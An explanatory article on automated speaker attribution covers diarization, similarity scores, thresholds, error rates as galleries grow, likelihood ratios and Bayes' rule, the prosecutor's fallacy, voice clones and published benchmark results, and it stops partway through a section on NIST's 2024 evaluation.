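# Automated attribution of speech to named people: error rates and accountability

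## How software puts a name to a voice

Speaker attribution means attaching a person's name to a stretch of recorded speech. An archivist can do it by ear or from a note in the tape box. Software turns the speech into a list of numbers, compares that list with lists made from the voices of known people, and outputs a name when two lists are close enough. Companies sell this software for meetings, interviews and customer calls. It also suits broadcasters' archives, which hold far more speech than anyone could label by hand. A misattribution is a wrong name, whether the voice belongs to another human or is synthetic.

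NIST, the US standards institute, has run public evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996 (NIST, 2024), and the methods have changed considerably since then. *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) dates one family of statistical models to about 2000, a more compact representation called the i-vector to about 2010, and neural networks taking the lead to about 2015.

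### One interview, step by step

Suppose a radio archive holds an undated recording in which a presenter interviews a guest and a second guest keeps interrupting. The box doesn't name the speakers. The archive's software has a gallery, the set of people whose voices it can name, made up of 20 politicians, each enrolled from about 20 seconds of speech. The software labels the first guest as X, a former minister.

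Software that names speakers begins with diarization, which splits the recording into turns by speaker and labels them "Speaker A", "Speaker B" and so on, without naming anyone. According to Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) in *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation*, most systems detect speech, compute a numerical description of each piece, and group the pieces that sound alike. Researchers usually score the result with the diarization error rate. As Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, this rate adds up speech the system missed, noise or silence it took for speech, and speech it gave to the wrong speaker. The total can mislead because it combines these different errors. On police body-camera recordings, *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports an error rate of about 45%, of which only 8 points were speech given to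 the wrong speaker. Those 8 points matter most to anyone who might be named, though missed speech can also do harm, for example when the missing word is "not".

The software can group speech wrongly by splitting the first guest into two speakers, perhaps because he grows angry halfway through, or by merging the two guests into one. Lee and colleagues argue that a split is often repairable, because both halves can still match the same enrolled person. A merge blends two voices into one description, so a single name may cover both guests' words. The researchers tested this by biasing a system toward each error on synthetic meetings of 8 to 30 speakers. The bias toward merging cut the share of correctly named segments from 88.8% to 86.8%, while the bias toward splitting raised it to 89.5%. On real meetings with three to eight speakers, the settings differed by only about a tenth of a percentage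 point, so an interview with three voices is probably at less risk than a crowded debate.

The second guest's interruptions are more likely to cause trouble. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven transcription systems on difficult conversations. Where people talked over each other, the systems assigned 71–93% of the speech to somebody but only 31–63% to the right person. Similar voices caused confusion even without overlap. Poor sound quality mostly garbled the words and had little effect on which speaker they were assigned to.

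Next, a neural network converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that recordings of the same person have similar embeddings. *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (Loweimi, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for the BBC Rewind archive, which covers 1948 to 1979. The system averages the embeddings of all the segments that diarization assigned to one speaker, and it can give longer segments more weight because they contain more of the voice. Any diarization mistake therefore affects the average.

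An embedding reflects more than who is speaking. Morrison and colleagues list reasons why two recordings of one person differ: speaking style, emotion, tiredness, the years between them, background noise, the room, the microphone, the telephone line and file compression. Recordings of two different people can also seem alike, which is worse for a stranger, who may be given someone else's name. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, found that recordings from the same or a similar session score as more alike, because the embedding also reflects the recording channel. If the archive enrolled X from a tape made in the same studio as the interview, a guest who is not X will score as more like X than they would have otherwise.

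The software then compares the guest's embedding with every embedding in the gallery. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. If X scores 0.62 and the next politician scores 0.41, X ranks first, but the 0.62 is not a 62% chance that the guest is X, or a probability of any kind. Ranking first also means little by itself, because someone in the gallery always ranks first, even when the guest is not enrolled.

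To avoid naming people who aren't enrolled, the software is supposed to accept the top name only if its score clears a set threshold. Heo and colleagues describe how a stranger can still be named when a shared recording channel raises the stranger's scores against many enrolled people at once and the highest score passes the threshold. They also show that a common correction, rescaling each enrolled person's scores against recordings of other people, can make results worse. When they used the enrolled people's own recordings for this on a set of Korean meetings, the share of correctly named segments fell from 82% to 42%. The software rejected nearly everything said by some people who had been enrolled in the same session as many others, while false alarms were concentrated on people whose samples were unlike the rest. The risk of a wrong name can thus depend on how an archive collected its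 samples.

Where to put the threshold is partly a question of values. NIST's evaluation makes this explicit with the quantity

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *P*) / *P*

where *P* is the probability, before any comparison, that the target person is in the recording. With equal costs and *P* at 1%, β is 99, so a system should accept only evidence at least 99 times more probable if the target is present than if not. A raw similarity score has to go through calibration before anyone can read it that way.

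Commercial products leave much of the choice of matching threshold to the customer. pyannoteAI, which sells diarization and identification, scores matches from 0 to 100 and sets the minimum at 0 by default, according to its manual, *How to identify speakers with voiceprints*. The manual suggests a minimum of 50 to 70 for stricter matching and warns that a voiceprint may match even when its owner is not in the audio. In its example, which uses a minimum of 50, a voice that scores 86 against "John Doe" gets the name, while another that scores 16 stays anonymous. pyannoteAI's *Confidence scores* recommends human review of segments with low scores, which is sensible but will not catch a stranger who scores high.

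The name comes from a label that somebody attached to a voice sample. If the label is wrong, every later match repeats the mistake. Loweimi and colleagues found this hazard in the BBC's catalogue, where a file's summary may name people who appear on screen but never speak. An archive that enrolled voices from such summaries could store a reporter's voice under a minister's name. Some products don't use a voice sample. AssemblyAI's *Speaker Identification* describes a service that infers names from what people say in the conversation, which would help if the presenter says "Thank you, Minister" but offers little if nobody mentions a name. OpenAI's *Speech to text* documents an older model, due to shut down in February 2027, that accepts reference clips of two to ten seconds for up to four known speakers.

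Finally, the archive adds the name to a transcript and publishes it. A wrong speaker label can distort speech that the software transcribed correctly, as He and colleagues point out. For example, "I never backed the dam" means something different from an engineer than from the minister who approved it. The score, the runner-up and the threshold stay in an output file unless the archive publishes them.

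### Verification and identification

Verification is a one-to-one test of whether two recordings share a speaker. A bank uses it to check a caller's voice against a sample from the customer the caller claims to be. In NIST's main task, the software likewise decides whether one given person speaks in a recording.

In identification, the software searches a gallery of enrolled speakers. The search is closed-set when the speaker is known to be enrolled, as in a recorded meeting where every participant gave a voice sample. The software can then pick the speaker with the highest score, without a threshold. The search is open-set when the speaker may not be enrolled, so the software must also decide whether to give a name at all. The radio interview is an open-set problem because the guest could be anyone who ever sat in that studio.

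Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether to name a speaker at all. *VoxWatch* (2023), a benchmark for finding listed speakers, reports that when a speaker is known to be on the list, a system picks the right person with over 99% precision. A good result on a closed set, where every speaker is listed, is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on an archive full of unlisted voices. Outside knowledge can narrow the search. In the workflow Lee and colleagues propose, a user states in advance which enrolled people attended a meeting, but an undated tape comes with no attendance list.

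An archive can also search for a voice without naming the speaker. Loweimi and colleagues built their BBC retrieval system to take a sample of a voice and rank files by how closely a voice in each one resembles it. A person can then listen and judge.

### Counting the errors

The same errors can produce very different percentages depending on what they are divided by. The table gives invented results for a test of the archive's gallery of 20. Testers ran 1,000 recordings of enrolled speakers and 1,000 of outsiders through the software at two thresholds. For the one-to-one rows, the software compared each enrolled speaker's recording with that speaker's own sample, and each outsider's recording with all 20 samples.

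| Outcome | Total | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-to-one, same person: rejected | 1,000 | 20 | 80 |
| One-to-one, different people: accepted | 20,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Enrolled speaker's recording: right name | 1,000 | 970 | 918 |
| Enrolled speaker's recording: wrong name | 1,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Enrolled speaker's recording: no name | 1,000 | 15 | 79 |
| Outsider's recording: some enrolled name | 1,000 | 300 | 18 |

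The false match rate is the share of one-to-one comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. At the lower threshold it accepts 400 of 20,000, or 2%, and at the higher threshold the rate is 0.1%. The software also wrongly rejects 20 of 1,000 same-person comparisons at the lower threshold. Because both error rates are 2% there, the equal error rate is 2%. This rate summarizes a system in one number, but operators can choose a different threshold, and the lower one would be a poor choice for an archive.

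Open-set identification needs two other rates, which Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) set out in *VoxBlink2*, a large collection of voices with an open-set test. The detection and identification rate is the share of enrolled speakers' recordings that the software accepts under the right name, here 97% at the lower threshold and 91.8% at the higher one. The false alarm rate is the share of outsiders' recordings that get an enrolled person's name, here 30% and 1.8%. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but also reduces correct identifications. At the lower threshold, the false alarm rate is 30% even though the false match rate is only 2%, because each outsider has 20 chances to be falsely matched.

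Neither open-set rate separately measures the 15 recordings in which the software gave one enrolled person another's name. The false alarm rate excludes them because it covers only speakers who are not enrolled. The detection and identification rate groups them with the 15 recordings that got no name, although a missing name and a false quotation are very different for the person quoted.

Inconsistent terms for errors add to the confusion. ISO/IEC (2021), the international standard for biometric testing, lists the false match rate under one-to-one comparison and has a separate "false-positive identification rate" for searches. Everyday use of "false acceptance" is even less consistent. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters ISO standard update coming* notes that the meaning depends on whether a person claims to match a sample or claims not to. In diarization, "false alarm"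 means noise or silence mistaken for speech and doesn't involve names.

### Three claims in one name

A reader who sees "X: From the very first day" in a transcript will normally believe that the voice resembles X's, that the recording is of X speaking, and that X said these words in this order and context. Comparing the voice with the gallery provides direct evidence only of the resemblance.

Suppose a presenter asks X in a broadcast, "Did you support the dam?" and X answers, "From the very first day." Later the presenter asks, "Did you take money from the builders?" and X says no. An editor then moves the first answer so that it follows the second question. The answer is a real recording of X, but the exchange never happened. The matching step cannot detect this edit, because the speaker's embedding is an average and does not depend on the order of the segments. If diarization finds the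 same segments, the embedding and the score for X do not change.

The second claim also fails for a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Suppose someone feeds old interviews with X into cloning software and types a confession. X never spoke the words, yet the voice may closely resemble X's, because the software is designed to produce the resemblance that the similarity score measures.

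A genuine recording can also lose its context. If X read aloud from an opponent's leaflet and the clip starts one sentence late, the voice, the speaker and the words are all genuine, but a reader will still take the opponent's view for X's own. Evidence about the second and third claims must come largely from provenance, the documented history of a recording from capture to publication, and an undated tape in an unmarked box has very little.

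### The people behind a label

The person named may be quoted as saying something she never said, and may not find out for years. Enrolling her voice took 20 seconds of an old broadcast and did not require her help. The person who really spoke loses the credit or escapes the blame. If the voice was cloned, there may be no real speaker, only whoever made the file.

The vendor builds the model, picks the default threshold and writes the instructions, usually without knowing where a customer's tapes came from. The archive or platform that publishes the transcript decides whose voices go into the gallery, how high to set the threshold, whether anyone listens before publication, and whether to name an uncertain voice or leave it blank. The reader who relies on the label, perhaps a historian or a journalist, has the least information. pyannoteAI's warning about matches to people absent from the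 recording appears in a manual for programmers, while the archive's website shows only the name.

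## What probability theory says about naming a speaker

The number of wrong labels in an archive depends on how many people are in the gallery and how many of the recorded speakers are enrolled, as well as on the error rate of a single comparison. Probability theory connects these quantities and can express how much one match should change a person's belief about who is speaking.

### How errors grow with the gallery

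Suppose the radio archive expands its gallery from 20 politicians to 6,000 public figures and sets the threshold so that each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match. The software compares a guest who is not enrolled with all 6,000, so he gets six false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that he has no false matches is 0.999 to the power of 6,000, or about 0.25%. The software would therefore match about 99.75% of unenrolled guests to at least one person in the gallery.

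For a false match rate *p* and a gallery of *N* people, the general formula is

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, applies this formula to screening systems in general and calls them unreliable once *Np* reaches about 1. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a gallery reaches that point with 1,000 people, and 63% of strangers would falsely match someone in it. To hold the false alarm rate to 1% with 6,000 people, the archive needs a false match rate of about 1.7 in a million, about 600 times lower than 0.1%.

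A larger gallery does not make any single comparison less accurate. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) reports that one-to-one error rates stayed level in tests on synthetic galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. But an archive that raises its threshold to offset a larger gallery misses more speakers. In *VoxWatch*, one model with its false alarm rate held at 0.5% missed 10.1% of listed speakers' recordings when the list had 50 people and 21.1% when it had 500.

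Enrolled people can also match each other. A gallery of 6,000 contains almost 18 million pairs, so even at a false match rate of 1.7 in a million, about 30 pairs would match by chance. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) treats this as a version of the birthday problem, which asks how many people it takes before two probably share a birthday. An archive can run these comparisons before it labels anything, to find out which of its politicians the software is likely to confuse.

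### Lookalike voices

Real comparisons are not independent. A man with an ordinary baritone may resemble dozens of enrolled politicians, while a man with an unusual voice may resemble none. Suppose half of all strangers have a false match rate of 0.19% and the other half have a rate of 0.01%. The average rate is still 0.1%, so the gallery of 6,000 still produces an average of six false matches per stranger. But strangers with the higher rate average 11.4 false matches and almost always match somebody, while those with the lower rate average 0.6 and match nobody 55% of the time. Overall, about 73% of strangers match somebody, compared with 99.75% if the comparisons were independent.

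Clustering of false matches lowers the chance of at least one false alarm when the average false match rate stays the same. Pollanen states that clustering raises this chance, but that can happen only if whatever causes the clustering also raises the average rate, as a shared recording channel might.

The measurements in *VoxWatch* fit this pattern. With the threshold set to miss 5% of listed speakers' recordings, one model's false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 16.1% as the list grew from 50 people to 500. If the comparisons were independent, the rate would have risen to about 22%. This suggests that the simple formula correctly predicts an increase but overestimates its size, though the check is rough because the researchers reset the threshold for each list.

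A low average error rate across all strangers is little comfort to the people affected. If the station's gardening expert is not enrolled and happens to sound like X, the software may credit X with the gardening advice every week, yet these errors would barely change the average.

For each enrolled speaker, Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Biometrics Security*, drew a number of other people of the same sex, picked the one whose recordings scored closest, and measured how often the software accepted that person. With 1,000 people to choose from and the strictest of three thresholds, the software accepted the closest match in 12–28% of comparisons, depending on the system and the speakers' sex. With 100,000 people and the loosest threshold, their statistical model predicted 95–98%. These percentages should not be applied to current software, because the systems are old.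 Their equal error rates on a standard test were 3.6% and 5.6%, while the best model in *VoxWatch* reached 0.41%. The problem remains, though, because the more strangers an archive contains, the closer the nearest one is likely to come to X.

The make-up of the gallery matters too. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, showed that the simple formula fails when people are more likely to match others of their own group. In their tests on photographs, false matches between a man and a woman were about a tenth as common as false matches within either sex. False matches between women were almost four times as common as those between men, yet in a gallery that was 90% male, men's false alarm rate overtook women's. Their corrected formula multiplies the chances of escape group by group:

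false alarm rate for group *x* = 1 − (1 − *p*ₓₓ)^*N*ₓ × (1 − *p*ₓᵧ)^*N*ᵧ

Here *p*ₓₓ is the false match rate within group *x*, *p*ₓᵧ is the rate between groups *x* and *y*, and *N*ₓ and *N*ᵧ are the numbers enrolled from each. The same arithmetic applies to voices, although the rates will differ. Suppose the archive enrolls 5,400 men and 600 women, with a false match rate of 2 in a million within each sex and 0.1 in a million between them. A male stranger then has a 1.08% chance of being falsely matched to someone in the archive, and a female stranger has a 0.17% chance, even though the one-to-one false match rates are the same for both sexes.

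### How many of the names are right

An archivist usually wants to know what share of the published names are correct, which depends heavily on who is in the archive. The table shows results for a system with a detection and identification rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 1%, run over a million segments of speech. Both rates come from a public benchmark. The table leaves out mix-ups between enrolled people, which would make every row somewhat worse.

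| Segments spoken by enrolled people | Right names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 261,000 | 7,000 | 97% |
| 10% | 87,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 8,700 | 9,900 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 870 | 9,990 | 8% |

Every row uses the same software and threshold. The number of wrong names hardly changes, because most of the speech in all four archives comes from strangers, but the number of right names falls sharply down the table. A collection of parliamentary debates might belong near the top of the table or above it, and street interviews near the bottom. With these error rates, wrong names outnumber right ones when enrolled people account for less than about 1.1% of the segments.

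An archive will badly misjudge the software's accuracy on the street interviews if it relies on a test using its parliamentary debates, in which 97% of the names were right.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

The table concerns labels in bulk. To judge a single recording, forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations:

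likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if X spoke / probability of the evidence if someone else from the relevant population spoke

The top of the fraction measures how similar the voice is to X's, and the bottom measures how common such a voice is. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, give a simulated example in which a disputed recording has an average pitch of 99 Hz. That pitch is 3.12 times as likely from the known speaker as from a random man in the relevant population. If the population's average pitch were 10 Hz higher, 99 Hz would be less typical and the ratio would be 6.68. If it were 10 Hz lower, the ratio would be 1.88, even though the two recordings would be just as similar.

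The relevant population is everyone who could plausibly have been the speaker if X was not. Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, illustrate its importance with a case in which witnesses saw a blond offender and the suspect is blond. If 80% of people in Stockholm are blond, the ratio there is 100/80, or 1.25, which gives almost no support for identifying the suspect as the offender. If 1% of people in Beijing are blond, the ratio there is 100. For the radio interview, a comparison with the general public would probably overstate the strength of the match, because the other people who might have sat in that studio are mostly public figures too, perhaps of X's age and with X's accent.

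Bayes' rule then says how far the evidence should move a belief:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone compares the voices, that X was the speaker. The posterior odds are the odds after the comparison. Suppose 10,000 people could have been the guest and the archive has no reason to favor any of them. The prior odds on X are then 1 to 9,999. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%. The probability is still low because so many other people could have been the guest. If X's voice always produced evidence this strong, about 10 of the 9,999 others would produce it too, so X would be one of about 11 candidates.

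Now suppose a studio diary shows that the guest was one of ten people, including X. This changes the prior odds to 1 to 9, which contributes as much to the attribution as the software does. With the same likelihood ratio, the probability that the guest was X is 99.1%.

The same rule explains the table of archives. The system correctly names 87% of segments from enrolled speakers and wrongly names 1% of segments from strangers, so a label favors a correctly named enrolled speaker over a stranger by a likelihood ratio of 87. When 30% of segments come from enrolled people, the prior odds are 30 to 70, and multiplying by 87 gives a probability of 97%. When 1% do, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the probability is 47%.

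### The prosecutor's fallacy

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if X spoke than if someone else did. Treating it as odds of 1,000 to 1 that X spoke is a mistake that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example with 10,000 possible guests, the mistake gives a 99.9% probability that X spoke, when the correct figure is 9%.

Morrison and Thompson work through a case on an island of about 1,000 people, a quarter of them blond. The offender and the suspect are both blond, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Someone who mistakes that ratio for the odds of guilt will put the chance of guilt at 80%, when the correct figure on this evidence alone is about 0.4%. The likelihood ratio equals the odds of guilt only when the prior odds are even. Morrison and Thompson report that prosecutors, judges, defense lawyers, journalists and forensic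 practitioners make this mistake, often unintentionally.

A statement such as "there is a 95% probability that X is the speaker" depends on a prior probability, whether or not its author chose one. Morrison and Enzinger object that a voice expert has no proper basis for choosing the prior, because it depends on the other evidence in the case, which is for the court to weigh. This is one reason forensic guidelines favor reporting the likelihood ratio. To work out the odds that X is the speaker, readers must then multiply that ratio by the prior odds, but an archive's website rarely gives either number.

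### Does a search weaken the match?

Nobody suspected X was the guest until the software searched the gallery. Forensic statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether a DNA match found by searching a database is weaker evidence than a match with someone who was already a suspect.

One side holds that a match found by searching a database is much weaker evidence, because a search through many profiles is more likely to turn up a chance match. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) recounts that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended in 1996 dividing the likelihood ratio by the size of the database. The statistician Anders Stockmarr formally defended this position in 1999. He objected to testing the hypothesis "this suspect is the source", because investigators could form it only after seeing who matched. They could have stated the hypothesis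 "the source is somewhere in the database" beforehand, and its likelihood ratio is smaller by a factor of roughly the size of the database.

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, argue that a single match is slightly stronger evidence after a search, because the search has also ruled other people out. If a database included everyone on Earth and exactly one person matched, that person would have to be the source. Yet the opposing view, that searching more people weakens a match, would make this match worthless because the search was bound to find somebody. It would also let a defense lawyer demand a search after an ordinary match and, if nobody else matched, claim that the search had weakened the case. Balding and Donnelly consider the chance that some member of the database would match irrelevant, because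 the court is trying one person.

Both calculations give the same posterior odds if each likelihood ratio is multiplied by its own prior odds. Suppose again that 10,000 people could equally well have been the guest, and that 6,000 of them are enrolled. Assume that the true speaker always matches, that anyone else matches with probability 1 in 100,000, and that the search returns only X. The search has then ruled out the other 5,999 enrolled people, which leaves X and 4,000 untested people.

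- For "X spoke" against "someone else spoke", the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is about 250,000. The posterior odds are 25 to 1.
- For "the speaker is in the gallery" against "the speaker is not", the prior odds are 6,000 to 4,000 and the likelihood ratio is about 16.7. The posterior odds are again 25 to 1.

If the archive had tested only X, the odds would have been 10 to 1, so the search has strengthened the case, as Balding and Donnelly say. *DNA database matches* (2020) treats the mathematics as settled, leaving only the choice of which ratio to report. Readers will be far too confident if they apply 250,000 to even odds, and will dismiss good evidence if they apply 16.7 to prior odds of 1 to 9,999.

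Balding and Donnelly add that the whole case may still be weaker after a search, because there may be no other evidence against the suspect. That warning applies to an archive that names X based only on the software's output.

The DNA example also fits voices poorly. A good DNA profile rarely matches by chance, while a voice system with a 0.1% false match rate produces an average of six chance matches when it searches a gallery of 6,000 people for a stranger's voice. Pollanen argues that Balding and Donnelly are right where chance matches are rare, and Stockmarr is right where they are common. Both approaches give the same posterior odds, but the distinction still matters in practice because the argument that a search strengthens a match assumes that only one person matched. If seven people clear the threshold and the software prints only the highest scorer, the reader sees what looks like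 a single match. Failing to match doesn't fully rule a person out either, since voice systems sometimes reject the true speaker.

### Calibration, and the cost of a confident mistake

All of these calculations need a likelihood ratio, and the software's raw output is a similarity score. Calibration converts one into the other. A common method, logistic regression, takes many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known and fits a straight line:

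log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = *a* + *b* × score

Suppose the fit on clean studio recordings gives *a* = −4 and *b* = 10. The interview's top score of 0.62 becomes a likelihood ratio of about 158, while the runner-up's 0.41 becomes about 1.3, which is almost no evidence. On noisy telephone recordings the fit might give *a* = −3 and *b* = 6, and the same 0.62 would become a likelihood ratio of only about 5. An archive that calibrated on clean speech but scored old telephone calls would overstate the evidence from that score about thirtyfold.

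A well-calibrated system gives likelihood ratios that match the frequencies observed in balanced tests. If testers run equal numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs through it, the pairs that receive a ratio of 100 should include about 100 same-speaker pairs for every different-speaker pair.

Researchers often grade likelihood ratios with a cost called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

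Each pair adds a penalty that is small when the likelihood ratio (LR) strongly favors the correct answer and large when it strongly favors the wrong one. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always outputs an LR of 1 gives no information and scores 1, and a badly calibrated system can score above 1.

Suppose a test has ten same-speaker pairs and ten different-speaker pairs. The system gives every same-speaker pair a ratio of 100 and every different-speaker pair a ratio of 1/100, so each penalty is 0.014 and Cllr is 0.014. The table shows how Cllr changes when the system gives one of the different-speaker pairs a different ratio.

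| Ratio given to one different-speaker pair | Penalty for that pair | Cllr for the whole test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/100 (right) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1.1 (slightly wrong) | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 (confidently wrong) | 9.97 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 (extremely wrong) | 19.93 | 1.01 |

A simple error count gives the last three rows the same result, one mistake in 20. Morrison and Enzinger argue that this is the wrong way to grade evidence, because a false ratio of 1,000 would mislead a court much more than a false ratio of 1.1. In the last row, a single answer makes the system worse than a system that always gives a ratio of 1, even though the other 19 answers were good.

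Calibrating with a straight line of positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so a stranger who scores higher than X's own recordings will still do so afterwards. But calibration can stop the system from reporting more certainty than its scores support.

### Adding the possibility of a clone

The usual likelihood ratio compares the hypothesis that X spoke with the hypothesis that another person did. Morrison and Thompson require the two hypotheses to exclude each other and, in the circumstances of the case, to cover every possibility. If someone could have cloned X's voice, the two hypotheses no longer cover every possibility, and the comparison needs a third.

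Suppose a recording of a confession appears online. Before comparing voices, an investigator puts the probability that X spoke at 0.50, that another person did at 0.45, and that the voice is a clone of X at 0.05. The software then reports a score 1,000 times more probable from X than from another person. If the clone is good enough to score just like X, the score is also 1,000 times more probable from the clone. Multiplying each prior by the relative probability of the score and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior probabilities:

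| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative probability of the score | Product | Posterior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X spoke | 0.50 | 1,000 | 500 | 90.8% |
| Another person spoke | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| Clone of X | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 9.1% |

The match makes it very unlikely that another person spoke. It also nearly doubles the probability of a clone, from 5% to 9.1%, because a clone would match as well as X's own voice. The odds of X over the clone stay at 10 to 1. An investigator who left out the clone would have put the probability that X spoke at 99.9%.

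A stronger match does not help. If the usual likelihood ratio were a million, the probability that X spoke would rise only to 90.9%. The ceiling is

highest possible probability that X spoke = prior for X / (prior for X + prior for the clone)

The highest probability that a voice match can support for X falls quickly when a clone is plausible from the start. An investigator might choose priors of 0.20 for X, 0.30 for another person and 0.50 for a clone if an anonymous account posts a damaging clip the week before an election. Even a perfect voice match could not raise the probability that X spoke above 29%. For a tape kept in the archive's vault since 1975, the prior for a clone is practically zero, and the two-way comparison between X and another person works as before.

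This argument assumes that the clone scores like X. If genuine recordings of X reached the observed score twice as often as clones did, the odds in favor of X over the clone would double from 10:1 to 20:1. If clones reached it more often, the odds would shift toward the clone. Clones could score that well if the forger trained the clone on the same old interview that the archive used to enroll X. If the clone does score like X, only other evidence can tell the two apart, such as the history of the file, a witness who was in the room, or a test for synthetic speech with known error rates.

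### What the theory cannot supply

The formulas require known error rates, and very low error rates are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a false match rate is below 1.7 in a million, testers would need about 1.8 million independent comparisons with no false matches. Sholokhov and colleagues could form 1,999,000 pairs from 2,000 speakers, but each speaker appears in 1,999 of them, so one man with a common-sounding voice could distort the result. Testers who used each person only once would need recordings of about 3.6 million people. They would also need to measure the rate on recordings like those in the archive.

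Priors are even harder to estimate. In its 2024 evaluation, NIST assigned them, setting the probability that the target person was present at 1% in one calculation and 0.5% in another. That is reasonable for a contest in which every system has to face the same conditions, but an archive needs priors that fit its own tapes. It can at least estimate how much of its speech comes from enrolled people by asking staff to identify the speakers in a random sample. The prior for a clone depends on who had a motive and the means to make one, which staff can't learn from a sample of old tapes.

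## What benchmark tests have measured

A benchmark for speaker recognition is a fixed set of recordings with known speakers. Researchers run their software on these recordings and count the errors, so the conditions are the same for every system. The best results on easy benchmarks are close to perfect. On harder ones, similar software can make ten times as many errors, and the error rate varies between people, languages and kinds of recording.

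### Celebrity clips and large galleries

VoxCeleb, the most popular benchmark, consists of short clips of celebrities taken from YouTube videos. In its standard test, software decides whether two clips, averaging about eight seconds each, have the same speaker. In 2024 Lin and colleagues reported that their largest model had an equal error rate of 0.17% on this test and 0.68% on a harder list of VoxCeleb pairs. They had trained the model first on VoxBlink2, which contains almost 10 million clips from 111,284 YouTube users, and then on a separate set of VoxCeleb clips.

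The same study includes an open-set test, which is closer to an archive's task. The researchers used a smaller model, with an equal error rate of 1.02% on the celebrity clips, to search galleries of 60, 600 and 6,000 people for the voices of both enrolled speakers and strangers. The table shows the detection and identification rate with five voice samples per enrolled person.

| People in gallery | 0.1% false alarm rate | 1% false alarm rate | 10% false alarm rate | No threshold |
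|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 97.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 600 | 91.6% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 6,000 | 24.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

The 87% and 1% in the earlier table of archives come from the bottom row. Some decline is expected as a gallery grows, but the drop from 87% to 25% in the largest gallery is suspiciously steep, and wrong labels in the test data could explain much of it.

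A few of the recordings labeled as strangers may actually contain enrolled people, perhaps because someone runs two YouTube channels or appears as a guest on another person's. The benchmark would count a false alarm each time the software correctly named one of these people. Avoiding these false alarms would require a threshold so high that it also excluded most genuine matches. At the threshold where the software names 25% of enrolled speakers' recordings, it should also name about 25% of the mislabeled ones. If 0.4% of the strangers' recordings were mislabeled, they would produce the entire 0.1% false alarm rate.

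An error of that size is plausible. Lin and colleagues took the test recordings from a cleaned subset of an older collection, VoxBlink. They checked a random sample of 50 speakers by hand and estimated that 72% of the labels in VoxBlink and 92% of those in VoxBlink2 were correct, but they give no figure for the cleaned subset. Most wrong labels would have little effect here, since the voice actually recorded would usually belong to someone outside the gallery.

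The effect of extra voice samples also suggests that some recordings labeled as strangers are actually of enrolled people. At a 1% false alarm rate, using five samples per person instead of one raised the detection and identification rate in the largest gallery from 66% to 87%. At 0.1%, the rate rose only from 21% to 25%. Extra samples help distinguish enrolled people from strangers, but they can't prevent false alarms when the supposed stranger is an enrolled person.

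Lin and colleagues suspect that their model had too little training data for a gallery of this size. Someone would have to listen to the highest-scoring "strangers" to settle the matter. Until then, the 87% figure is safer to rely on than the 25% figure, because mislabeling of 0.4% would explain only about a third of the false alarms at the 1% rate.

### NIST's 2024 evaluation

Error rates on celebrity clips are a poor guide to error rates on telephone calls. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on VoxBlink2 had an equal error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb's celebrity clips. On recordings from NIST's 2024 evaluation, its equal error rate was 8.06%, even after further training on telephone speech.

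*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 11 teams from 26 sites took part. The speakers phoned friends and relatives and filmed themselves talking, in Tunisian Arabic, French or English. Each test recording contained roughly 5 to 60 seconds of speech, and the samples used to enroll speakers contained about 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some comparisons matched a phone call with a video or one language with another. The rules prohibited teams from listening to the recordings. They also excluded comparisons between men and women, which would have made the task easier.

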